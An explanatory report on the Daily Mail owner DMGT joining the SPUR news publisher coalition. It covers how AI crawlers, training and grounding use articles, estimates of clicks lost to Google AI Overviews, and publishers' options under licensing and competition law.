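# Daily Mail owner DMGT and the SPUR publisher coalition on AI use of news

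## What DMGT joined in November 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Daily Mail and General Trust (DMGT) is the British newspaper group that owns the Daily Mail, Metro, The i Paper and New Scientist. In November 2026 it joined the board of SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a non-profit coalition of news publishers that writes common standards for how artificial intelligence (AI) systems use journalism. AI products now answer questions by drawing on publishers' articles, usually without permission or payment, according to Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication and an associate member of SPUR. Owen's *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (2026), published by the American site Nieman Lab on 18 November, linked to Press Gazette's coverage, so DMGT announced the move that day or shortly before.

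DMGT said it would "play a major role in shaping the rules and standards" for media content in AI applications. Owen Meredith, its managing director for public policy, said AI companies scrape publishers' work (copy it from the web automatically) without consent or transparency. He called this a commercial threat that "no news organisation can combat alone". He argued that publishers gain leverage over AI developers by working together and can establish better terms for the whole industry.

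David Buttle, the founder of SPUR, whom the Reuters Institute introduces as a consultant formerly at the Financial Times, said a working market in news content needs standards and infrastructure that let publishers state how others may use their content, see how others use it, and show when someone has ignored their instructions. He said no publisher can build these alone, but each can use them on its own terms.

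SPUR does not bargain, though Meredith's talk of leverage and better terms sounds like bargaining. According to SPUR's *Frequently asked questions*, the coalition is not a collective licensing organisation, and its members keep full autonomy over their own commercial relationships. DMGT would therefore still negotiate its own price, and any leverage it gains has to come indirectly, from AI companies adopting a standard that many publishers share.

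### DMGT, DMG Media and Daily Mail

Lord Rothermere controls DMGT, a private group. Its consumer brands reach 90 million readers a month worldwide, and Dailymail.com, formerly Mail Online, is the seventh largest news website in the UK by monthly audience, according to Press Gazette. Associated Newspapers' *Annual statement to the Independent Press Standards Organisation 2024* (2025) lists Irish editions of the Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday, and describes the website as global, with independent editorial operations in the United States and Australia.

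Accounts of the SPUR announcement call the new board member DMGT, DMG Media or the Daily Mail because DMGT, the parent group, reorganised on 18 June 2026. It renamed its consumer news division from DMG Media to Daily Mail and left it with the Mail titles and their digital brands (Ponsford, *DMG Media becomes Daily Mail with Vere Harmsworth as exec chairman*, 2026). Metro moved to a second division, Harmsworth Media, which already held New Scientist and The i Paper. Both divisions are now part of Associated Newspapers, whose board Lord Rothermere chairs. His son, Vere Harmsworth, runs the Daily Mail division as executive chairman.

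Buttle welcomed "DMG Media" to the board five months after DMGT dropped that name, and the Irish trade site Adworld was still using it on 27 November. Taken strictly, the name would exclude The i Paper and New Scientist, which already belonged to Harmsworth Media before the reorganisation. But DMGT made the announcement as a group, so the seat probably belongs to the whole group.

### SPUR and its board

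The idea for SPUR came out of a complaint about costs. At a media conference in June 2025 Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, said publishers were each spending more every year "in just trying to hold stuff back", and suggested a "kind of NATO for news". The nickname stuck. On 26 February 2026 the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the coalition, as Tobitt reported that day in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping* (2026). The heads of the five organisations signed an open letter to other media leaders. AI developers, they wrote, had copied and reused their reporting and archives with no common standards for permission or payment. (Some later accounts put the launch in March. One source of the error is SPUR itself, in SPUR's *Mediahuis joins as founding member*, its press release from May. Its June release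 goes back to the end of February.)

Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher with more than 30 news brands, joined SPUR in May as the first founding member from outside Britain. In early June SPUR announced 30 new members at an industry congress in Marseille, which brought the total to 36. By the summer it had almost 60, according to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*. In October more than 40 others joined, including the New York Times, the Atlantic and the Economist, bringing the total to 80, from over 20 countries. The London Times, which is easily confused with the New York Times, is on neither of the two membership lists that Press Gazette printed at that point. The Swiss publishers Tamedia and 20 Minuten joined on 3 December.

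The headline figure counts trade bodies as well as publishers. The UK's News Media Association is a member, as are newspaper associations from Brazil, Japan and Chile. The members also have different strategies towards AI companies. Some are suing them, some have signed deals with them, some are doing both and others neither. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023 and signed a licensing agreement with Amazon in 2025. SPUR can keep such different members partly because it makes so few commercial demands of them.

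DMGT joined SPUR at the top tier. SPUR calls the organisations on its board "founding members" because they pay more than other members, even if they joined months after the founding. Published lists of these founding members differ. Press Gazette's November article names eight, including DMGT. Its 2 December article, *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks*, also names eight, but not all the same ones.

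| Board member | Joined | On Press Gazette's November list | On Press Gazette's December list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Financial Times | February 2026 | Yes | No |
| Guardian Media Group | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Sky News | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Telegraph Media Group | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Mediahuis (Belgium) | May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| CMA Media (France) | June 2026 | No | No |
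| Associated Press (US) | June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| DMGT | November 2026 | Yes | Yes, as DMG Media |
| Schibsted (Norway) | 30 November 2026 | Not yet a member | Yes |

Schibsted joined between the two articles, as Aarli-Grøndalen reported in *Schibsted går inn i styret i internasjonal KI-koalisjon* (2026). CMA Media, a French publisher unrelated to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, is harder to explain. In SPUR's June release, its deputy chief executive, Jean-Christophe Tortora, speaks of joining "at board level", and SPUR's list of founding members from that month includes it. Yet InPublishing's *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member*, also from June, leaves it out of the existing founders. If CMA Media had since left, SPUR would presumably have taken it off its website, but it was still listed there in early December, according to Media News' *Szwajcarskie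 Tamedia i 20 Minuten dołączyły do koalicji wydawców SPUR w sprawie AI* (2026). It seems likelier that one list omitted CMA Media by mistake and the next copied the error than that the company left.

Much the same is true of the Financial Times. It was on the November list, none of these articles mentions it leaving, and Media News still counted it among the founders on 3 December. On that reading, the board had eight members before DMGT joined, nine afterwards, and ten once Schibsted joined.

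### One article's route through an AI system

Meredith called the problem scraping. The word covers several things an AI company can do with an article, and they need different remedies, so it helps to follow one article through the system. In an invented example, the Daily Mail's website publishes a 900-word report at seven in the morning on failings at a hospital, the result of several weeks' work.

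Within minutes a crawler arrives. A crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages for a search index or an AI system. A compliant crawler first reads robots.txt, a plain text file in which the site's owner lists crawlers by name and states which pages each may fetch. The file is not legally binding, and a crawler that ignores it can still fetch the page.

Keeping a crawler out requires a technical barrier. A workshop report issued by the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, distinguishes such barriers from statements of what the publisher wants. Robots.txt, terms of service and embedded metadata are statements. Paywalls and selective blocking, in which the server refuses requests from particular programs or network addresses, are barriers. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) points out that the two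 can easily contradict each other on the same site, since its robots.txt may forbid a crawler that its firewall lets in.

Suppose the crawler copies the hospital report. The oldest use for the copy is in a search index, which lets a search engine match the page to a query and show a link. Readers who click the link reach the Daily Mail's site, where the advertising is, so publishers have mostly wanted their pages indexed.

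The copy may also be used in training, which sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. Software splits the text into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each one from those before it. Each prediction leads to a small adjustment of the parameters that makes the correct token slightly more probable next time. The hospital report is one of many millions of documents, and its lasting effect is mostly a tiny change in those numbers, although models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially passages that many sites have copied. DMGT cannot remove the article from the model by changing robots.txt later, because the file applies only to future visits.

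Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts an existing model for a particular purpose. A developer that wants better news summaries might collect a few thousand articles, including the hospital report, pair each with a good summary and train the model on the pairs. This changes the parameters again, but it requires far less text than the initial training, and the quality of each example matters more. Well-edited journalism is therefore presumably worth more per word in fine-tuning than in initial training.

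Neither process gives a model today's news, since months usually pass between the gathering of training text and the model's release. AI systems rely on grounding for that. When someone asks an assistant what went wrong at the hospital, the system finds the Daily Mail's report and adds its text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model draws on it to write an answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the system repeats the process when the next person asks, and a single article can be used in thousands of answers in a day. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, use web pages in this way.

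The text for grounding can come from an index that a crawler filled earlier, or from a user-triggered fetcher, a program that visits a page when a person asks about it. OpenAI's fetcher is called ChatGPT-User, and Perplexity, Google, Meta and Amazon have their own. To the Daily Mail's server, a fetcher is another automated visitor, but according to SPUR, the five companies' developer documentation allows fetchers to bypass robots.txt on the ground that a human made the request. SPUR wrote to all five about this in December. Anthropic states that its own fetcher, Claude-User, honours robots.txt. Even if a publisher blocked every training crawler and they all complied, its reporting could therefore still appear in an assistant's answers the same day.

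A publisher may want to treat these uses differently, for example by welcoming the search link, refusing training and selling access for grounding. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a Content Signals Policy that lets sites state such choices in robots.txt. It adds three signals, *search*, *ai-input* and *ai-train*, and a site can answer yes or no to each. Crawlers can still ignore these signals. Some crawlers also gather pages for search and for training on the same visit, so a site that blocks such a crawler to avoid training loses the search link too.

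DMGT's servers record only the visit. Their logs might show that a program with a certain name took the hospital report at 7.04, but not whether the text then went into a search index, a training set or two thousand answers. Buttle's three aims therefore differ greatly in difficulty. DMGT can begin on the first by itself, with a text file. The second depends on records that only the AI company holds, and the Content Telemetry Standard, which SPUR released in October, is a format for handing them over. The third is to show that someone ignored an instruction. DMGT can do this alone when a crawler gives its real name and fetches a forbidden page, but it needs the AI company's records when the breach is in how the copy was used afterwards.

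## Working out what AI search costs the Daily Mail

DMGT's server logs do not record readers who get an answer from an AI Overview without clicking a link, so the company has to infer its losses from click-through rates (the share of a link's appearances that end in a click). If people click the Mail's link less often on results pages with an Overview than on pages without one, the difference gives some idea of how many visits were lost.

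Google has exact figures for clicks from AI Overviews, but in mid-2025 publishers could not see them. Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, combined these clicks with clicks from ordinary links. Google Analytics could not separate them either, because both arrive with the same referrer, the label that shows where a visitor came from. DMG Media, DMGT's news arm, made this complaint in August 2025 in a response to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The response, *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, also contains the company's most detailed estimate of the damage.

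### The August 2025 estimate

Authoritas, a company that tracks search results, took 5,000 keywords from the Mail's Search Console data and checked which produced an Overview. It then compared click-through rates from 18 June to late July 2025. On desktop in the UK, people clicked the Mail's link 25.23% of the time when it ranked in the top ten and there was no Overview. When there was an Overview and the Mail's link was visible, they clicked 2.79% of the time, a fall of 89%. The fall on mobile was 87%, and the American figures were similar (85% and 87%).

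Authoritas also found that Overviews appeared for 7.5% of the UK keywords on mobile in April 2025, when tracking became possible. By 10 July they appeared for nearly 14%, and for 20.9% in the United States.

The 89% is a fall in the click-through rate on one kind of search, and its effect on total clicks depends on how common that kind is. Campaign Asia's *‘The weather is changing’* wrongly described it as a fall in visits to DMG Media's websites and, in a picture caption, as a fall in the number of Google searches.

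If 14% of mobile searches show an Overview and clicks on those searches fall by 87%, the Mail loses about 12% of its clicks from Google. Of every 100 clicks it would otherwise have had, 14 would have come from the affected searches, and it loses 87% of those. If Overviews spread to half of all searches, the same calculation gives a loss of about 44%. DMG Media cited an estimate that half of American searches already showed them.

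The sum treats a share of keywords as a share of searches, although some keywords are far more popular than others. It also assumes that both kinds of search would draw equal clicks if there were no Overviews. To relax the second assumption, let *c* be the share of searches with an Overview, *f* the fall in clicks on them, and *r* the number of clicks such a search would have brought without its Overview, as a multiple of what other searches bring. Then:

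loss = *c* × *r* × *f* ÷ (1 − *c* + *c* × *r*)

When *r* is 1, this reduces to *c* × *f*, the 12% above. The loss is about 6.5% if the affected searches would have brought half as many clicks as the others, and about 21% if they would have brought twice as many.

### Why the two kinds of search differ

Google shows AI Overviews far more often for queries phrased as questions than for other queries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending American queries through Google in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the questions and 9.5% of the rest.

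The Mail sees a similar pattern. Its director of search engine optimisation, Carly Steven, said that celebrity queries such as "Ed Sheeran wife" were the most likely to trigger an Overview and that breaking news rarely did (Tobitt, 2026, *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’*). Someone who types that query may only want a name, which Google's answer boxes could often supply before Overviews existed. Such searches probably never produced as many clicks as searches about breaking news.

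Branded searches, in which people add the newspaper's name to their query ("Meghan Markle Daily Mail"), are at the other extreme. They supply over 60% of the Mail's search traffic, according to Digiday's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*, which covered a talk Steven gave in October 2025. People who type the paper's name presumably click its link most of the time. If these searches are mainly in the group without Overviews, they raise that group's click-through rate for reasons unrelated to AI, and the 89% figure is too high.

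The Mail's other figures give some reason to suspect this. Steven presented an earlier set at a conference in Krakow in May 2025, which Tobitt covered for Press Gazette in *Google AI Overviews leads to dramatic reduction in clickthroughs for Mail Online*.

| When | What the Mail compared | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Average click-through rate with and without an Overview | Down 56.1% | Down 48.2% |
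| May 2025 | Searches where the Mail ranked first | From about 13% to under 5% | From about 20% to 7% |
| August 2025 | No Overview and a top-ten rank, against an Overview and a visible Mail link | From 25.23% to 2.79% (down 89%) | Down 87% |
| October 2025 | Searches where the Mail ranked on the first page | Down 80–90% (devices not separated) | Down 80–90% (devices not separated) |

In May, the Mail's desktop click-through rate without an Overview was about 13% when it ranked first. In August it was 25% when the Mail ranked anywhere in the top ten, even though lower links normally draw fewer clicks. DMG Media quoted typical rates for Google's top ten links that ranged from 27.6% down to 2.4% by position. An average of 25% looks too high for ordinary searches, so the keyword mix or the method probably changed between the two sets of figures. Digiday presented the move from 56% to 80–90%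 as a sharp drop within five months. Some of it may be real, but the figures do not come from one consistent series.

The coverage figure also has a problem. In May Steven said tracking data had overstated how many of the Mail's keywords were affected. It counted "Meghan Markle", one of the site's biggest keywords, as having an Overview when the AI text was only inside the "People also ask" box further down the page, where it does less harm.

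Some individual losses were still very large. The Mail ranked first in the United States for "Noor Alfallah news", a query about a film producer that people searched about 18,000 times. The query brought the Mail about 6,000 clicks before an AI Overview appeared and 100 afterwards.

### What happens when someone removes the Overview

The cleanest way to measure the effect of an Overview is to hide it from some people and compare them with others making the same kinds of search. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with a browser extension that American volunteers used in January and February 2026. The extension deleted each Overview as the page loaded for one randomly chosen group, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the participants in that group and the control group noticed no change or were unsure.

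On searches where Google supplied an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The Overview therefore removed about 38% of clicks, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no Overview, one group made 0.63 clicks per search and the other made 0.66, a difference small enough to be chance.

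By these numbers, the equal-clicks assumption is nearly right across the web as a whole. Searches that triggered an Overview would have brought an average of 0.61 clicks without it, against 0.66 for the rest. The blended loss over all searches was about 19%, as clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, with Overviews appearing on 42% of searches. Simple multiplication would have given 16%, and much of the gap comes from that chance difference in the searches without Overviews.

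For one newspaper with mostly branded traffic, *r* could still be far from 1. But the experiment makes it hard to accept that an Overview by itself removes nearly nine clicks in ten. Even the first ordinary link, which lost the most, lost only about half its clicks when an Overview was at the top of the page, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12. At 14% coverage, a drop of that size would mean the Mail loses about 7% of its Google clicks instead of 12%. The Mail could be unusually easy to replace, given how much celebrity news it publishes. The result also does not transfer exactly, because the volunteers were all using Chrome on desktop computers and their clicks went to every sort of website.

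Two weaker studies produced similar results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits to pages without an Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The difference in ordinary clicks persisted after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. However, they did not collect the results pages until 10 and 11 April. DMG Media reported that Overview coverage in America doubled overnight that month, so some of the pages counted as having Overviews may not have had them when people saw them. That would probably make the two groups of pages look more alike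 than they were.

The other study, by Authoritas itself, went to the CMA as part of a separate legal complaint. It used 3,500 search terms based on stories that British publishers ran in one week of April 2025. *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025) reports that clickthrough rates fell by 47.5% on desktop and 37.7% on mobile, about half the falls that Authoritas found for the Mail a few months later. Google called the study inaccurate and said the search terms did not represent news sites' traffic.

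The Authoritas study also found Overviews on 12.5% of searches about current stories and 30.3% of searches about stories at least a year old. This fits DMG Media's observation that an Overview often replaces the box of news links once a story stops trending, after six to nine hours. So the hospital report in the earlier example would lose relatively few search readers on the morning of publication and more later.

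### The effect on all of the Mail's traffic

On stage in October 2025, Steven called the 80–90% fall a "big, scary number" but said the effect had not been catastrophic. She could not recall the exact effect on total traffic but said it was a "very, very low single-digit" percentage.

The Mail's own figures support her. Tobitt reported that by February 2026 the Mail was finding Overviews on about 12% of its non-branded UK keywords on mobile. If clicks on those searches fell by 87%, the worst estimate, the Mail would lose about 10% of its non-branded clicks. Non-branded searches bring less than 40% of its search traffic, so this is about 4% of search traffic. Over 60% of all its traffic comes from people who go straight to the site, so search brings less than 40%, and the loss is under 2% of total traffic. With the American coverage of 19%, it would still be under 3%. These estimates assume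 that branded searches lose no clicks, and they would rise quickly if those searches did.

DMG Media told the CMA in 2025 that it expected coverage to keep rising, but coverage levelled off, at least for the Mail's keywords. The 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment is much higher, probably because it is based on everything people typed, including the many questions newspapers don't try to answer.

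The Mail could lose more even if coverage doesn't rise, because Google also has AI Mode, a chatbot-style search page that answers every query with AI text. DMG Media found that searching for the paper's name there produced a summary of its history, apparently taken largely from Wikipedia, where an ordinary results page would offer the day's stories. This threatens the traffic from branded searches, which has protected the Mail so far. Agarwal and Sen switched a third group of volunteers to AI Mode and recorded 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 on ordinary Google. Many people in that group dropped out or bypassed the extension, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

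Wikipedia gives some idea of how much smaller the effect of Overviews can be across a whole site than on single searches. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English articles with their German and French versions during 2024, when Overviews had reached American readers but not most German and French ones. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at about 15%, a figure Xu and colleagues still cite. The newer estimates include many readers who never saw an Overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed Overviews on only some searches that year.

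### Google's claim that the remaining clicks are better

Google disputes that publishers are losing out. Its head of search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that Google still sends billions of clicks to websites every day. According to Search Engine Journal, she also said the total was "relatively stable" from year to year and that more of the clicks were good ones, meaning the visitor did not go straight back to Google. She says Overviews mainly remove visits from people who wanted a single fact and would have left at once.

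Newspapers could be losing a lot of traffic even if Google's total clicks are stable, because that total covers all websites. Tobitt cites Similarweb estimates that Google's traffic to the 40,000 largest US sites fell by 2.5% in 2025, while traffic to sites in the "newspapers" category fell by 11%.

To test the claim about quality, DMG Media compared its top 100 article pages that had Overviews with its top 100 that did not, between March and mid-July 2025. Visitors to the pages with Overviews spent less time on the site and had a higher bounce rate, meaning more of them left without going further. DMG Media took this as evidence against Google. But the two sets contained different articles, and an article that answers a simple question may hold readers for less time however they arrive. DMG Media also could not tell which visitors had clicked a link inside an Overview, for the reason it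 had given the CMA.

The randomised experiment is a much better test. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between their groups in bounce rate or in time spent on the sites people visited. If Overviews mostly removed worthless visits, the remaining visits should have lasted longer on average, with fewer bounces. The experiment also found no sign of the increase in searches that Google says makes up for fewer clicks on each, though two weeks may be too short for habits to change.

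### DMGT's accounts and the figures for 2026

The accounts give a gloomier picture than Steven did. In the year to September 2025, DMGT's digital advertising revenue fell by 15% to £148.3m (Tobitt, 2026, *DMGT reports revenue dip as Google changes hit traffic for Mail publisher*), a drop of about £26m. DMGT said Overviews had hurt traffic by reducing click-throughs to news sites. Subscription revenue rose by 10% to £133.6m, a gain of about £12m that offset a little under half of the advertising loss. Adjusted operating profit in the consumer media division still grew by 5%, to £56m.

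A loss of 2% or 3% of visits can't explain a 15% fall in advertising. The accounts also cover Metro, The i Paper and New Scientist, some of which may depend more on search than the Mail does, but other causes must still account for much of the fall. Similarweb estimated that Mail Online's visits in March 2025 were 19.5% lower than a year earlier, and that was before the spring jump in coverage. DMG Media told the CMA that a Google spam policy had forced the Mail to remove its discount code pages in 2024, which wiped out a valuable source of revenue, and that a change to Google's ranking system in June 2025 was hurting it badly. Two earlier ranking changes, in 2018 and 2019, had each cut its referral traffic by around half, with no AI summaries involved.

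*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) separates news publishers' direct visits from their search visits, and both fell after Google introduced Overviews in May 2024. An AI summary on a results page does not obviously stop people from typing in a newspaper's address, so the fall in direct visits is another reason not to blame Google for all of the lost traffic.

DMGT and Steven also had different audiences. DMGT was pressing the CMA to make Google pay for content, so it had a reason to stress the effect of Overviews. Steven was speaking to people in the trade and had some reason to sound in control. Her account, that Overviews had made an existing problem worse but were not its root cause, fits the numbers better.

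In December 2025 the Mail's UK digital audience was 18.1 million people, 14% smaller than a year earlier, but the total time spent with the Mail rose by 1%. This would fit the Mail losing casual visitors and keeping its regular readers. Casual visitors are worth less in advertising. Direct visits make up about 60% of the Mail's traffic but 75% of its page views, so each one brings about twice as many page views as a visit from elsewhere. But the Mail still needs some new readers to reach its target of a million digital subscribers by October 2028.

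DMGT published those accounts in February 2026, so on the same timetable its results for the year to September 2026 would appear early in 2027. Until then, the best guide to 2026 is the experience of other publishers, which varies widely. Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror and Daily Express, said its page views fell by 40% in the first half of the year, and its digital revenue fell from £61.1m to £54.2m, as LBC's *Reach sales slide as online views dented by Google AI answers* reported. In February the Telegraph's search director said the paper had not felt Overviews "hugely", and the magazine publisher Bauer said its search traffic had fallen by a single-digit percentage. Across the industry, Google search referrals to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*. The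 fall in Europe was 17%. These figures include every cause of decline, so none of them measures the effect of AI summaries alone.

The CMA has since imposed a rule on Google that should produce better data. The *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI search features, as well as referral data they can use to judge the quality of the traffic. Google can combine the figures for Overviews and AI Mode. DMGT could then replace some of Authoritas's estimates with real counts, but it would still not know how many people would have clicked without the Overview. Finding that out requires hiding Overviews from a random sample of users, and Google is in the best position to do it.

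## Deciding to join: the alternatives, and what a board seat buys

A publisher that thinks AI companies are using its journalism without paying can sue them, sell them a licence, wait, or act with other publishers, and many do more than one. According to Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, OpenAI has about 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits, several from groups of publishers.

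### Suing

A lawsuit can bring damages, and a judgment can set a rule that helps every publisher. But the publisher that sues has to pay for the case and may wait years. The New York Times's case against OpenAI, which began in December 2023, had not reached trial by October 2026. Even so, USA Today and several newspapers it owns sued OpenAI that month, The Straits Times reported.

In the United States these cases depend largely on fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence from companies that had trained models on books, though one judge said such training would often be illegal. The question is still open for the news publishers suing OpenAI.

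Britain has no equivalent of fair use. Its exception for text and data mining (using computers to analyse large amounts of text) covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies articles in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission. But most developers train their models elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its main training claim against the image-generator company Stability AI during a London trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. The government consulted on copyright and AI in December 2024. The data act that followed in 2025 required ministers to report on the subject but left out proposed amendments to strengthen copyright, as the law firm Hausfeld explains in *Broken News*.

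These rulings are mostly about training, but a newspaper may lose more from grounding, in which an AI system uses current reporting to answer questions. Buttle told the media journalist Ulrike Langer in July that a precedent-setting American judgment on grounding would probably create a licensing market, because paying for a licence would become cheaper than infringing.

DMGT has sued Google in the United States, but over advertising technology, the systems that sell ad space on publishers' pages. Press Gazette's *Daily Mail joins coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* mentions no DMGT copyright claim against an AI company and no licence with a large AI company. This is weak evidence that neither exists, since the article is a short report about SPUR.

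### Signing a licence

A licence brings money sooner and without a trial. Le Monde has signed with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. The Guardian and the Financial Times both have deals with OpenAI and cash deals with Google for displaying their content in AI products, Tobitt reported when SPUR launched.

The main drawback is that the publisher agrees a price without knowing how its articles will be used. As Langer points out, an AI company can measure which articles its systems fetch, how often and for what purpose, but the publisher sees none of this data.

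Not every publisher can get an offer. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent over a decade at Google and now advises Mediahuis, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Britain doesn't quite fit this pattern, since OpenAI has signed at least two publishers there, the Guardian and the Financial Times. But because it already licenses British news from them, OpenAI may see less reason to pay the Mail for a third account of the same events.

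DMGT has signed at least one AI deal. In 2024 its news arm bought a stake in ProRata, an American start-up that promises to share revenue with publishers whose work its answers use. The deal also gave ProRata access to the archives of the Mail, Metro, the i and New Scientist, according to Press Gazette's *DMG Media invests in publisher-friendly generative AI start-up Prorata*. It gave early support to one way of paying for news, but did nothing to make OpenAI or Google pay.

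### Waiting

Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, held off joining. Its chief executive told staff in March 2026 that the company was speaking to SPUR and similar groups in America but wanted to find "the right fit". Reach was not on the membership lists Press Gazette printed in October.

Waiting costs nothing at first and keeps a publisher's options open. The publisher can also benefit from lawsuits other publishers have paid for and standards they have written. Meanwhile, AI systems go on using its articles, and it still has to pay for its own technical defences. DMGT waited almost nine months before joining SPUR.

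### Acting with other publishers

Publishers who act together can share anything from a file format to a single bargaining position.

| Group | What its members do together | Common price? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) | Bargain and sue as one body | Yes | Interim deals with five search engines; lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn |
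| RSL Collective (Really Simple Licensing) | Offer AI companies one licence covering all members' content | Yes | Licensing plan not yet active around May |
| SPUR | Write technical standards and test defences against scraping | No | First standard released in October |

DPCMO dates from 2021 and represents almost all of the Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. The RSL Collective is much looser. Its members can opt content in and out, and Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* describes the partnerships as non-exclusive. An Arena Group executive told Digiday there was "no downside to participating", which also suggests members commit to little.

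RSL's size is unclear. Its co-founder Doug Leeds told Digiday in November 2025 that it had over 50 partners, and later told the Reuters Institute that it had about 1,500 members. Tobitt gives 1,500 as the number of organisations that have endorsed RSL's technology, so the larger figure probably includes many that have not joined the collective licence.

DMGT could also join RSL. The Reuters Institute lists the Guardian and the Associated Press among RSL's members, and both are on SPUR's board.

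### What board membership involves

Besides the founding members on its board, SPUR has three membership tiers, according to Tobitt's *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (2026). Standard members are publishers that pay an ordinary fee. Associate members pay a nominal fee because they are small or want to show support without a full commitment. Affiliates are bodies that represent publishers. NewsBrands Ireland, which represents DMG Media among other companies, joined as an affiliate in late November, according to Adworld's *NewsBrands Ireland Joins International Coalition on AI and Publisher Rights* (2026). DMGT therefore now has a link to SPUR through a trade body as well as its own seat.

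SPUR does not appear to have published its fees or voting rules, and its FAQ covers neither. DMGT might have joined as one of nine board members with equal votes, or the five founders might have kept some extra power.

SPUR's money comes from its members. The founders had paid for everything up to June 2026, when SPUR expected membership fees to provide additional funding. This keeps SPUR independent of AI companies, but it needs publishers to keep thinking the fee is worthwhile.

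In August SPUR told members that it had yet to become a legal entity but was close to finalising the legal framework for an industry-owned non-profit, according to the Independent Media Association. Under English law an unincorporated group can't own property or sign contracts in its own name, so a person or company has to do so on its behalf. If this work was unfinished when DMGT joined the board in November, the board's formal powers and duties were still being settled.

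In return for its fee, DMGT gets a say in which standards SPUR writes next and how it promotes the existing one. It also gets work that SPUR shares with members, such as the results of tests of how well publishers' sites keep scrapers out. It gives up very little, because members can still sue, sign their own deals or refuse to deal at all, and SPUR describes its standards as recommended.

### Why SPUR can agree on a standard but not a price

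SPUR does not negotiate or set prices, but it plans to form a view on how AI companies should pay, for example each time they crawl a page or each time a system uses it to produce an answer. Buttle favours counting uses in answers, because a system can fetch an article once, store it and use it many times.

Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, told the Marseille congress in June that collective licensing would "minimise the outcome". He presumably meant that a strong publisher can get a better price alone than as part of a bundle.

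Competition law gives another reason. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, a rule known as the Chapter I prohibition. The CMA's *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025) explains that the rule covers collaborations between direct competitors, including selling jointly, exchanging information and developing standards. Many of these are legal, depending on how they affect competition.

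DMGT, the Guardian and the Telegraph compete for readers and for sales of news to AI companies. If they agreed to accept no less than £5 per thousand answers, they would be fixing prices, and an AI company could no longer get a lower price by playing one against another. If they agreed only on how to count a thousand answers, each could still set its own price.

*Environmental sustainability agreements and competition law*, a government guide to a different kind of collaboration, classes price fixing as a "by object" restriction, meaning that it is by nature likely to harm competition. A regulator therefore doesn't have to show that a particular price agreement had bad effects. Agreeing prices through a coalition would not help because, according to *Collaborating with competitors?* by the law firm CMS, decisions by trade associations also count as agreements. Rivals with a combined market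 share of 10% or less generally fall outside the rules, but not if they fix prices.

Joint selling can still be legal under section 9 of the act, which exempts some agreements because of their benefits. According to the headings in the CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), the main tests are that the agreement produces efficiencies, consumers share the benefits, the restriction is indispensable, and competition survives. Thousands of small websites might pass, because no AI company would negotiate with each of them. SPUR's board members would find it harder to show that joint selling is indispensable, since several have already sold licences individually.

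The CMA treats standards more leniently, with a "soft safe harbour" for certain agreements on developing them, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. The usual conditions are open participation, a transparent procedure, no obligation to use the standard, and access to it on fair terms. SPUR seems to do reasonably well on these. It held a public consultation, the standard is open source, and members don't have to use it. Only journalism organisations and their trade bodies can join, but AI and infrastructure companies could comment on the draft.

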